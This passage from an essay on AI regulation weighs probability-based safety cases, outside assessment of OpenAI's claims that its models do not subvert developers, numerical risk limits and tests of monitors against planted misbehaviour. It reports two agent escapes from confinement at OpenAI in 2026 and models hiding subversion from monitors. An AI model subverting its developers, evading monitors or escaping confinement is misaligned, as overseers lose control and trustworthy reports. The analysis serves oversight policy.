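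Probability estimates suit claims about single requests because some requests have results that are soon visible. For example, an operator can count how many of a coding agent's actions wrongly deleted something and compare the total with a monitor's estimates. A good match is almost no evidence that the estimates are accurate for requests for help with a toxin, where harm is rare and may never be discovered. A Scientist AI is meant to handle such requests, but LawZero has not yet demonstrated one.

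Some claims are hard to support with either kind of evidence, and developers are already making them. Four outside organisations agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not make them do so.
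- They have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Assessors can run the tests, search the records of internal use, and estimate how often monitors catch models deliberately trained to be subversive, although a model that became subversive on its own might hide it differently. The claim about training is the hardest to assess, because nobody can write a specification of "no incentive to subvert" for a large neural network, and there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate a probability.

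### Whether regulators should set a numerical limit

A regulator could require developers to show that the probability of a model causing a catastrophe is below a fixed figure, such as one in 1,000 a year. The main reason to use a number is that verbal rules leave unclear how much risk people are accepting. Two companies can both believe they have "sufficiently minimized" a risk while one accepts a hundred times as much as the other. Regulators can also add up numerical risks across the industry, where a limit that seems strict for one model may be far too loose. If ten companies each release five models a year, and each model carries a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is up to 5% a year.

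The usual objection is that such figures would be falsely precise. If one careful assessor estimates a risk of one in 100,000 and another estimates one in 50, whether a model passes depends on whom the regulator asks. Supporters can reply that the regulator should use the highest risk estimate consistent with what the assessors can defend, as in conservative Bayesian inference. This addresses the false precision, but most frontier models would then be unable to pass at present. A worst-case figure below one in 1,000 requires total doubt about the safety case to be below one in 1,000, and Barrett and colleagues thought that even 95% confidence in a small part of a safety case would be hard to reach.

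People who want AI development to slow down may consider this the right result, since an airline could not fly an aircraft on such weak evidence. Others will say that it turns a safety rule into a ban. They disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and a numerical limit would at least make that disagreement explicit. But a regulator might adopt a strict limit and then accept optimistic figures to avoid enforcing it.

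Critics also point out that the company being regulated would produce the probability estimate. This is a problem even for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which depends on far less judgement than a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI proposed in December to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, but InfoCom reports that the company's published values come from its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare.

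Outside assessors can help, but OpenAI's current arrangement limits them. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi considers this weaker than Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The EU's powers go further in principle, because the Commission can demand documents and test the model itself.

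The objection also applies to rules without numbers, since companies judge for themselves whether they have met those too. But outsiders can later score some numerical estimates against what happened. Suppose a company had estimated a 1% chance per quarter that one of its agents would get past its confinement. If that estimate had been right, the probability of two separate escapes in the same quarter, as happened at OpenAI between July and September 2026, would have been about one in 20,000. A regulator would then have good reason to distrust the company's figures for rarer harms.

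In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies choose an acceptable level of risk and use it to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because tests can measure capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. Anderljung later became a vice-chair for the EU Code, whose signatories also rely mainly on capability levels.

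Regulators could already set numerical limits for individual safeguards. For example, they could require a monitor to miss fewer than one in 100 planted cases of misbehaviour. Outsiders would write the cases and keep them secret from the developer. If the monitor caught all of 300 cases, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it met the limit. A developer could pass this test today, and a regulator could repeat it whenever the model or the monitor changed.
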